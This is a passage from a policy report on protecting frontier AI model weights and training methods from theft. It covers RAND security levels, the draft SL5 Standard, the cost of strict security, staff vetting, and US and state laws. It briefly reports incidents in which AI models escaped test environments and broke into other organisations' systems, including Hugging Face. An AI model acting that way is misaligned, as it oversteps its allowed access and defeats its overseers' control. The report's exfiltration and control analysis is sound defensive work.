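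A separate limit for each server works better. Dividing the 300 gigabytes a day among the 463 servers in the earlier example gives each server about 0.65 gigabytes. An intruder who controlled one server and could use its entire allowance would need more than eight years to copy the full file, or about six months to copy the compressed one. But an intruder with a hundred servers would be a hundred times as fast, and a service that also sends voice or video needs a far larger allowance. Brown and colleagues also leave out of their model insiders with portable drives, whom no network limit can stop and who could fit the 125-gigabyte compressed file on a memory stick.

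Brown and colleagues considered three other defences. One makes the weights harder to compress, and another keeps changing parts of the system so that the weights are harder to find. They preferred the third, a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner prove where a copy came from. The watermark is cheap and reasonably robust. It might deter a company that wanted to sell a stolen model, but not an intelligence service that kept the copy to itself.

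### Protecting methods as well as weights

Limits on outgoing data don't protect algorithmic insights. A page of text is about three kilobytes, so a limit of 50 gigabytes a day would let through more than 16 million pages. Developers can also let most employees use a model without letting them read its weights, but researchers have to understand a training method to use it.

RAND extended its framework to insights in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a meeting in San Francisco in May 2025 and the rest separately. The study sets out 44 ways to obtain insights and five insight security levels, matched to the same five grades of attacker. An organisation has to protect its weights to an appropriate level before adding measures to protect its insights, because access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it. It may reasonably choose different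 levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights.

A method that hundreds of engineers use every day is harder to protect than one that a small team keeps to itself, because it can leak from more places. Outsiders can work out some insights from the finished product, and office security can't prevent that. An insight that rivals will discover for themselves in three months may not be worth much protection.

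The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person knows only the parts they need, as in OpenAI's Strawberry tent. RAND's first two security levels require little beyond good ordinary practice. The third requires a company to formally classify its information, run a programme against insider threats, divide up its network and check its suppliers. RAND thinks a company could probably do all this and still operate as a normal business.

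Unlike locks on files, compartments can slow research. Researchers often make progress by hearing about a problem in someone else's project, and compartments prevent some of those conversations. The protection also weakens whenever someone changes jobs. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some OpenAI employees nine-figure signing bonuses, according to Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. An employee who accepts such an offer takes along years of know-how without copying any files. Foreign companies can recruit people too, and the line between hiring an expert and buying a former employer's secrets is hard to police.

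The reported SL3 ratings concern weights, so they don't show how well either company protects its methods, which are probably less secure.

### What a single rating leaves out

The accounts of the Financial Times report don't name the assessors or describe their methods. An assessor who only reads a company's policies and interviews its security team will learn which measures exist on paper, but could miss weaknesses that months of trying to break in might reveal, such as a forgotten test account like the one Russian hackers used to get into Microsoft. Two people's description of an unpublished assessment is useful evidence, especially when Anthropic's own reports are consistent with it, but officials shouldn't treat "SL3" as a measurement.

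It also isn't clear which systems the assessors looked at. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so Anthropic's security depends partly on those companies' buildings and staff. Anthropic warned in August that its exposure grows as it adds computing power from providers whose security is uneven. Even an accurate rating could miss the easiest way for an attacker to get in if it covered only Anthropic's own offices and networks.

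A single number also hides how uneven a company's defences are. RAND stresses that strong defences against one kind of attack don't protect against the others. A developer might have SL4 network security but check its job applicants no more carefully than a typical start-up does. An overall rating of "about SL3" would suggest that the developer was fairly safe from everyone but states, even though a criminal could get hired with a false CV. A list of ratings by type of attack would be more informative than the average, and the lowest rating would matter most.

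Ratings also go out of date, and AI is speeding this up. RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND marked the ones it thought could change very quickly, including those for distillation. The experts gave both criminal groups and ordinary state operations a 20 to 40% chance of copying a model this way. Two years later, Anthropic counted hundreds of millions of exchanges that Chinese companies had collected from Claude. RAND may have had a more complete copy in mind than these companies obtained, but few people reading the scores in 2024 would have expected copying on that scale.

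RAND's grades of attacker are also becoming outdated, because RAND defines them largely by people and money. According to CyberScoop's account of Anthropic's September 2026 findings, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) adds that attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. If a model can do 80 to 90% of the work, as Anthropic estimated for the 2025 campaign that used Claude Code, 10 to 20 people could take on a job for which RAND assumed 100.

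Even with an excellent model, a criminal group can't tap a country's telephone network or promise its spies protection from prosecution, as a state can. AI has therefore probably narrowed the gap between OC3 and OC4 most for attacks over the internet and least for those that depend on people or physical access. Defenders also use AI, and a developer often has access to a stronger model than its attackers do. Anthropic, for example, uses its models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests other models.

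Attackers seem to have gained more than defenders so far. Anthropic reached that conclusion about its own position in April, even though it had one of the best models to defend itself with. A company that met SL3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since would probably not meet it now.

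## What it would take to keep out the strongest states

In 2024 RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach SL5, the level meant to stop a top-priority operation by a leading cyber power. Some of the equipment needed did not exist, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. SL4, which should stop ordinary state operations, is easier to reach but would still change how researchers work and how developers build data centres.

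### How the defences change above SL3

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table shows how RAND strengthens the defences against six kinds of attack.

| Attack | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights out over a network | Software that lets staff use the weights but not read them | Connections too slow to carry a copy quickly | No outside connection for training and most research |
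| Reading the weights from a hacked server | Machines that do nothing less sensitive | Chips that decrypt the weights only internally | Tamper-proof devices that can't output the weights |
| Bribing or planting an employee | Background checks, and two approvals for changes to sensitive code | Screening like that for people who handle nuclear weapons | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Picking up signals from outside | Monthly searches for hidden devices | No phones nearby and no machines in view of a window | Shielding like that for top-secret material |
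| Tampering with equipment or software | Suppliers that the security team has reviewed | Audits of the code inside hardware | Only in-house or exceptionally trusted suppliers |
| Using several unknown software flaws | Two independent layers of defence | Four layers | Eight layers |

At SL4 the limit on outgoing data is physical, such as a slow cable, so an intruder who takes over every computer in the building can't raise it by changing settings. RAND suggests capping outgoing data at about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a two-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years to send out, but a copy compressed to 125 gigabytes would take only 15 months.

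SL5 allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, if several people approve the transfer. If a thief could get the same compressed copy past those reviewers, moving it out within that limit would take two and a half months. RAND set both figures before Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief can compress a model, so a developer should now choose lower ones.

Isolation can also fail, for example if a technician brings in an infected memory stick, so the machines inside need their own defences.

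One such defence is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. The chip generates a key that never leaves it, decrypts the weights internally, runs only code the developer has approved, and releases only the model's answer. An intruder who controls the rest of the server finds only encrypted weights in its memory. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security.

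Even approved code can leak a model's weights. RAND gives the example of a program that outputs a single weight. It looks harmless, but someone who runs it enough times can get the whole model.

Two-person approval protects against an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened, and against a thief who has stolen one employee's login. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights also have to wait at least 24 hours, so a thief who has taken over several accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight.

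Shielding protects against spies outside the building, who can sometimes reconstruct data from the faint radio signals that computers give off. Controls on suppliers address the risk that someone alters a chip in the factory, which could give an attacker a hidden way around every other protection, including shielding and encryption.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 under Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. It aims to let American developers activate SL5 soon after deciding they need it. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months for this.

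In March 2026 the Task Force published a first draft of its requirements, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft's target for readiness is 2028 or 2029. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and the Task Force thinks states will have strong reasons to steal models that can do AI research.

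The standard builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, which are individual safeguards such as a rule about who may enter a room. Many high-security organisations already use the catalogue, so the draft can concentrate on what SL5 adds. The draft covers 43 controls in ten families, one of which comes from a companion NIST guide on suppliers.

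| Family | Controls | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two approvals for sensitive commands; screening of all incoming data |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Double doors, escorts and radio shielding |
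| Program management | 1 | A programme against insider threats |
| Personnel security | 3 | A risk level for every job, with matching checks and agreements |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features in chip contracts; checks on outside developers |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Alternative suppliers; inspections for tampering and counterfeits |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Isolated networks, capped output and encryption |
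| System and information integrity | 5 | Checks on start-up code, chip software and harmful inputs |

A developer would need many more controls than the 43 in the draft, ten of which mostly refer the reader to existing NIST guidance on suppliers. The draft starts with facilities, hardware and workforce because a company can't arrange them at short notice, and later versions will add the rest.

An SL5 site would have a network with no outside connections, containing one or more "Weight Enclaves". Only systems that need direct access to the weights would run inside an enclave, and staff could not write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by a model would run outside the enclave on a confined machine.

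No part of this network serves the public. In a conference talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) asked whether a developer could keep serving a model to users at all under SL5. RAND proposes a tamper-proof device that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers, but it knew of no such device in 2024. For now, SL5 best suits unreleased models.

### Three controls from requirement to evidence

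The control on exfiltration requires hardware that caps the data leaving each enclave at a rate the developer chooses. If the developer wants a theft to take at least two years and assumes that a thief can compress the weights to 125 gigabytes, the cap is 125 gigabytes divided by 730 days, or about 170 megabytes a day (2 kilobytes a second).

That is about 57,000 pages of text a day, which is plenty for human readers. But the 25,000 AI agents in the earlier example would produce about 5 megabytes a second, 2,500 times the limit. They would have to do most of their work inside the enclave and send out only results, or short plans for weaker models to carry out. The developer could set a somewhat higher limit, because data that leaves an enclave is still inside the wider isolated network.

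The control requires regular exfiltration tests as evidence. An auditor could check the developer's calculation, measure the connection's real capacity, and read the results of attempts to get dummy data out. RAND recommends using both automated software and a human team for these attempts.

The dual-authorisation control requires two people to approve sensitive commands, such as copying the weights. For operations on the weights, at least one must be a "custodian", someone in the highest of five vetting tiers. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. The draft doesn't specify what proof an auditor should demand, but a simple test is to have one administrator try to run a sensitive command alone. The auditor could also compare the approval records with the records of access to the weights, and treat any access without two approvals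 as a failure.

The control on hardware separation requires an AI chip to prevent the server it is installed in from accessing its memory, even if an intruder fully controls that server. The developer has to put this requirement in the purchase contract, because the chip's designers must include the feature before manufacturing begins. When the chips arrive, the developer tests a sample by trying to read their memory from the server, checking their cryptographic proof of identity, and trying to load unapproved software, which the chips should reject.

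Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet this requirement because they rely on the server's main processor to protect their memory. Sampling can also miss altered chips. If someone had altered one chip in a hundred, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including one, and the tests might not detect the alteration.

The developer's own security chief certifies that the buildings comply. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. An official should assume it gives less, since the security chief may also have to meet the company's launch dates.

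### What has to start first

RAND generally advises developers to finish one level before starting the next. But a developer that needs several levels within a few years should start the slowest work immediately. The sources give no full timetable, so the groups below are approximate.

| When to act | Steps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months before SL5 is needed | Reduce access to the weights, require two approvals, block outgoing traffic by default | The developer can change its own software and rules |
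| Years before | Order secure chips, set up staff vetting, find alternative suppliers | Other companies or the government have to act too |
| Before construction | Choose the site, design sealed and shielded rooms, plan protected cable routes | Builders can't easily add these around working machines |

Most of Anthropic's teams met their new security targets within a few months in 2026, which supports the first row. The choice of site matters because each enclave has to fit in one facility. A developer that has already spread its chips across several sites would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives, which could make training across sites impractical.

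The standard requires shielded cabinets around the machines that process the most sensitive models. The cabinets weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. A developer might be able to install them in an existing hall, but it can't add a missing security feature to the design of a chip it has already bought.

The Task Force is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. The mock centres should show which requirements are practical. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present path, AI will probably start automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

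### What strict security would cost

Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but gives no breakdown. The SL5 Standard contains no budget. Neither source estimates how much SL5 would delay a new model or slow research, although these effects may matter more than the expense. For illustration, if SL5 slowed research by 20%, a developer would lose nearly two and a half months of progress each year, which is most of the three-month lead that the best closed models have over open ones.

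The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

Protecting methods would disrupt daily life more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and on-site living quarters among the measures at the top level. Their experts mostly agreed that such measures would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much and that leading engineers would not want to move to a data centre in the desert.

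### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, argues that companies will not pay for enough security on their own. If a foreign state plants a backdoor and saves it for a war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't.

Nevo therefore proposes a national effort lasting two to three years, with two White House offices, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, coordinating the agencies:

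- The NSA and CISA would help developers search their software for weaknesses, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite it more securely.
- DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund or help develop more secure AI hardware.
- The Commerce Department would trace the suppliers of AI hardware and software, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with parts.
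- CISA and a defence counterintelligence agency would design screening for staff with sensitive access.
- The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months to find their weaknesses.

The government would also study whether it could convert existing sites, then build small pilot data centres that run finished models but don't train new ones. Full-scale centres would follow if the pilots succeeded. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

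Starting with pilots is sensible, because they would reveal many of the problems before the government spent tens of billions. They could also be used to protect a model that turned out after training to need unusual security. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in encryption in 2026 would have been good candidates.

### Whether any defence would hold

Some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Others thought SL3 was enough against everyone. No working SL5 site exists, so nobody can settle the disagreement by pointing to one.

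RAND argues for eight layers because a state may know of many software flaws that the defender doesn't, and may have other surprises. If an attacker had a 70% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers were independent, it would get through two layers 49% of the time and eight layers only 6% of the time. But a corrupt employee who could bypass four of the eight would raise that to 24%. The calculation shows why RAND wants each layer tested separately, and why adding more software doesn't make up for weak checks on staff.

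SL5 could be worth having even if it eventually failed. States can run only a few top-priority operations, so a developer that stopped anything less would force them to choose their targets. Delaying a theft also makes most stolen models less valuable, although delay helps less with a model that can find weaknesses in encryption.

### Whether it would slow the most careful developers

If a cautious developer were the only one to adopt SL5, it would lose ground to less cautious rivals and might slow its own safety research. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, gives researchers full access to the weights and so fails to meet even the SL3 rules.

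Nevo proposes preparing SL5 without necessarily using it. Building the tools and sites need not slow research, and a developer could switch when a model became dangerous enough. This is a good reason to start the slow work now, but if the switch took six months, the model would be exposed for much of the period when it was most valuable. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide to switch before it knew exactly what the model could do.

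Developers could also jointly commit to stricter security for internal models that pose more risk than their best public ones, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes. The stricter rules would not affect most products and would place a similar burden on every company that signed. Foreign rivals that didn't sign would still gain time, so the agreement would work best for models whose theft would do more harm than the delay.

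### Vetting staff fairly

Under the SL5 Standard, everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. People in higher tiers have more duties, such as reporting foreign contacts, giving notice of travel and accepting limits on later jobs. The company repeats the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. The SL5 Standard is newer than RAND's recommendations but more lenient on this point, since RAND asks for a check every six months on staff with access to the weights, even at SL3.

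Private checks may miss a trained spy because a company can't search intelligence files. Government clearances would go deeper, but Thiergart called them too slow for the industry. Thiergart also said many technical staff are not American citizens and some could not be replaced. The talk gave only informal estimates of their number, but developers would lose people they need under a citizens-only rule.

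Vetting can also harm many honest people to find a few spies. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, including five spies, and its checks flag 80% of the spies and 2% of everyone else. The checks would flag four spies and about 100 honest employees. If the checks treated relatives in China as a warning sign, employees of Chinese descent would probably make up a large share of those 100.

At a House hearing on Chinese espionage in June 2026, John Yang of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice called for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). He was responding to broad measures against people of Chinese descent, and the same concern applies to vetting at AI developers.

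A fairer system would apply the same checks to everyone in a given job, monitor conduct such as unusual downloads, and let people contest decisions. RAND cites Defense Department research on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reporting channels are therefore useful, but in most cases nobody had noticed anything. Two-person approval and capped output protect the weights whatever an employee's background, and they reduce the harm when vetting fails.

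Developers would still need help from lawmakers. State privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring that the standard calls for. Nevo suggests that screening may need exceptions to employment law and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Strict security would make developers harder to check. At SL4, RAND wants developers to keep important details of their defences secret and deny third parties any access to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also have companies review what employees publish. Outside researchers could no longer study a model's internals, and employees might be unsure which concerns they could legally discuss.

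Some of this is avoidable. Outsiders could test a model through a restricted interface without receiving its weights, and a secure chip could let them verify which software it was running. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers at their second level and above. RAND also says employees should know how to report suspected improper access outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

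Developers could also publish the results of security tests without revealing the methods. For example, a developer could report that a hired team tried 20 times to steal dummy weights and succeeded twice. The public would learn a great deal about the developer's security from this, with very little benefit to attackers.

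## Security duties in laws and voluntary agreements

The main AI laws and agreements do not require developers to reach a specific level on RAND's scale, and most don't name an attacker. Some require companies to describe how they protect their weights, while others only invite them to work with a government. The table shows where these laws and agreements stood at the start of December 2026.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Names weights? | Attacker to withstand | Who checks | Penalty | In force? |
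|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Developers that volunteer | No | None | Agencies test the models, not the defences | None | Since June 2026 |
| Memorandum NSPM-11 (US) | Willing companies, and suppliers of AI to security agencies | No | "Adversaries", with no level | The agencies | Suppliers can lose contracts | Since June 2026 |
| White House accord (US) | Six companies | No | None | An auditor the company hires, and its board | None | Signed September 2026 |
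| FRONTIER Act (US) | Developers above spending and revenue thresholds | Yes | None | Auditors and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day | No, still a bill |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes | Insiders and outsiders, with no level | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers | Yes | None | Attorney general and a new state office | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |
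| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large developers | Yes | None | A yearly independent auditor | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Passed in 2026 |
| AI Act and its code (EU) | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Yes, in the code | Non-state outsiders, insiders, and others the developer expects | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
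| Testing arrangements (UK) | Developers that volunteer | No | None | AISI tests the models | None | Yes |
| Review and registration (China) | AI services for the public | No | None | Regulators | The service can't launch | Yes |

Only the European code describes types of attacker in any detail, and it includes state hackers only if the developer expects them. None of the texts specifically requires developers to protect algorithmic insights. These insights therefore have little legal protection beyond trade secret law, which punishes theft after it has happened.

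### The White House's review of new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, an instruction to federal agencies, on 2 June 2026. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no instructions on how developers should guard their own models. It mainly covers the defence of other computer systems and the hacking abilities of new models.

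The director of the NSA sets a secret threshold for those abilities, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. They may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order states that the scheme does not authorise a compulsory licence.

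Officials presented the details to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House in August but decided not to publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the contents from people familiar with the meeting and other press reports. During the 30 days, the submitted model stays in a high-security environment. The system logs access in detail, and the developer's employees can make only limited use of the model.

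That may be stricter than the protection many models get the rest of the time. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for four months before release, and open models match it three months after release. The weights then need close protection for about seven months, and the review covers one of those months. Officials reportedly want models that are almost ready to launch, so the scheme leaves out the earlier versions that researchers use every day.

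The review could also create a new target for attackers. The public doesn't know whether the government receives a copy of the weights or only tests the model through an interface. A copy would need strong protection, given the reported breaches at American agencies in December.

### Security as a condition of government contracts

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it as directing agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is narrower, because it directs them to form partnerships with "willing" companies.

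The agencies had 120 days to do this, until 3 October. They may share intelligence about threats, attack a company's systems to find weaknesses, help it vet staff, work with it on research it couldn't do alone, and improve the security of data centres. The memorandum specifically mentions malicious distillation. This help closely matches what RAND and Nevo think developers need from a government, but a company can decline all of it.

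The memorandum has more force over companies that sell AI to the security agencies. The agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no adversary or commercial company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

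Losing a defence contract could hurt a large developer more than a fine of $1 million. But the contracts mostly protect the systems the government uses. A developer could run a well-guarded copy of a model for the Pentagon while leaving the model's unreleased successor on a less secure research network. The government could close that gap by buying only from developers that meet a given security level throughout the company. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act also uses the Pentagon's buying power to improve AI security.

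The memorandum also orders a classified annex and a set of baseline security practices for the agencies' own AI. If the agencies publish the baseline practices, developers could adopt them too, but the memorandum doesn't require developers to do so. The annex can guide only people who are allowed to read it.

Congress has not filled the gap through its yearly defence bill, at least in the versions both chambers' committees wrote in the summer. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a programme to report faults and incidents in the Pentagon's own AI systems. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, lists a Senate provision to stop contractors from disclosing government data without permission or training commercial models on it. The Senate provision does not protect AI companies' models from spies.

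### The accord of 29 September

Of these documents, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the best-known signatories: Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

The companies agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text:

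1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer lists cybersecurity, alongside biological and chemical threats, as an area in which a model could be dangerous. The quoted passages don't mention model weights, theft or foreign governments. The later layers check the first layer's controls, so an auditor could approve every control at a company whose weights a competent spy could copy.

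Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links this emphasis in the wording to a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Some of the controls might also help against thieves, since a system that detects a model sending data where it shouldn't could also detect an intruder doing the same.

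Still, the accord is weaker on theft than the promises companies made three years earlier. In July 2023, seven developers promised the Biden administration that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider safeguards to protect unreleased weights. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies again promised to protect their weights.

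The accord also leaves out companies that hold other developers' models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the White House but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies offer Claude through their cloud services, and Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models.

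Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't specify how auditors should test the controls, and it leaves each company to find its own auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December. The companies are due to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They committed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. The announced topics are again how models behave and which systems they enter.

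Those standards could still cover protection against theft. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on good practice, and a shared minimum for weight security would be an obvious topic. Competition law is one obstacle. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. An agreement to delay models until their security improved could look like such coordination, so the companies would be legally safer if the government had requested the delay.

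### The export order on Claude

The administration can also issue binding orders. On 12 June 2026 it used an export control directive to block access to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable for people who are not American citizens, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The directive suggests that officials have legal powers they can use quickly when a model worries them. But it controlled who could use Anthropic's models and set no requirements for guarding the weights, and an export licence rule doesn't stop someone from stealing them. The government could perhaps allow foreign sales only if a developer met a security standard, though Congress might want a say in using export law that way.

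The order is also hard to reconcile with the administration's case for voluntary measures, because a company that had cooperated fully still had to withdraw a product at short notice. Published security conditions might be stricter than today's arrangements but easier for companies to plan for.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, co-sponsored it. According to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models, and in August he was pressing for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. In late October, Crowell & Moring described the bill as still under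 consideration in Congress.

The bill would require a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework would have to cover, among other things, "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

The bill leaves the strength of that cybersecurity to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks. The Under Secretary could require developers to withstand ordinary state operations, the level RAND calls SL4, or could ask only for "reasonable" protection. That choice would matter more for the security of model weights than most of the bill's other provisions.

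The developers' deadline is later, one year after the bill becomes law. If it became law in January 2027, the minimum requirements would be due by July, and developers would need their frameworks by January 2028. The SL5 Task Force aims to be ready in 2028 or 2029, so the timing would be reasonable for SL4 but tight for anything stronger.

#### Developers the bill would miss

A company counts as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as a large one if, over the past three years, it has also both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on an unreleased model and sold nothing would not count as large, so it would have no duty to write a framework, even though a foreign intelligence service might want its weights.

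The computing-power threshold will also miss increasingly capable models over time. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps halving every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, then in two years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with an eighth of the computing power. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. Obernolte may have wanted to reassure small companies that the rules won't gradually extend to them, but this limit also prevents regulators from adjusting the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

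#### What counts as a catastrophe

The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

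A stolen model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon would fit, but one that summarised intercepted messages for a foreign ministry or helped a rival catch up probably wouldn't. The last two are among the most likely uses for stolen weights. The cybersecurity requirement mentions weights directly, so a developer couldn't ignore it. But the developer could argue that modest protection was enough because the theft was unlikely to kill anyone.

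The test for the very largest developers has a similar weakness. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether a developer's precautions are "adequate", which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A model that promised large medical advances could therefore pass even if its weights were poorly secured. A better security test would be whether stronger protections would cost less than the harm they prevent.

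Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million.

### Three state laws

State laws already contain most of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American group that studies data policy, finds that an earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan closely tracked the three state laws, including their requirements on weights.

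The state laws require companies to keep their published promises. If a developer writes that two people must approve any copying of the weights and then stops following the rule, the attorney general has grounds to sue. But a developer that makes few promises can comply without doing much. The laws may even discourage ambitious promises, since prosecutors can check whether each one is kept. Publication could counter this if customers and journalists compared the frameworks, though developers can withhold details that would help attackers.

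An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, went further and would have required developers to protect their models appropriately against "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". "Advanced persistent threats" is the security industry's usual term for skilled, patient groups, many of which work for states. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as CSIS notes, cover only developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry.

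Most of that opposition concerned other matters, such as a duty to be able to shut models down. Few people would object in principle to guarding against skilled hackers. Still, California lost the clause that comes closest, in any of these texts, to naming the attackers involved.

The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Illinois's law is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). But if the law sets no minimum for security, even a good auditor can only check whether a company follows its own framework.

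Congress may also override these laws. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the three state laws to be among those most affected. Protection would improve if Congress replaced them with a federal rule requiring companies to defend against a named class of attacker, but if it removed them before the federal minimum was ready, companies could for a time have no legal duty in the United States to protect weights.

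### The European code

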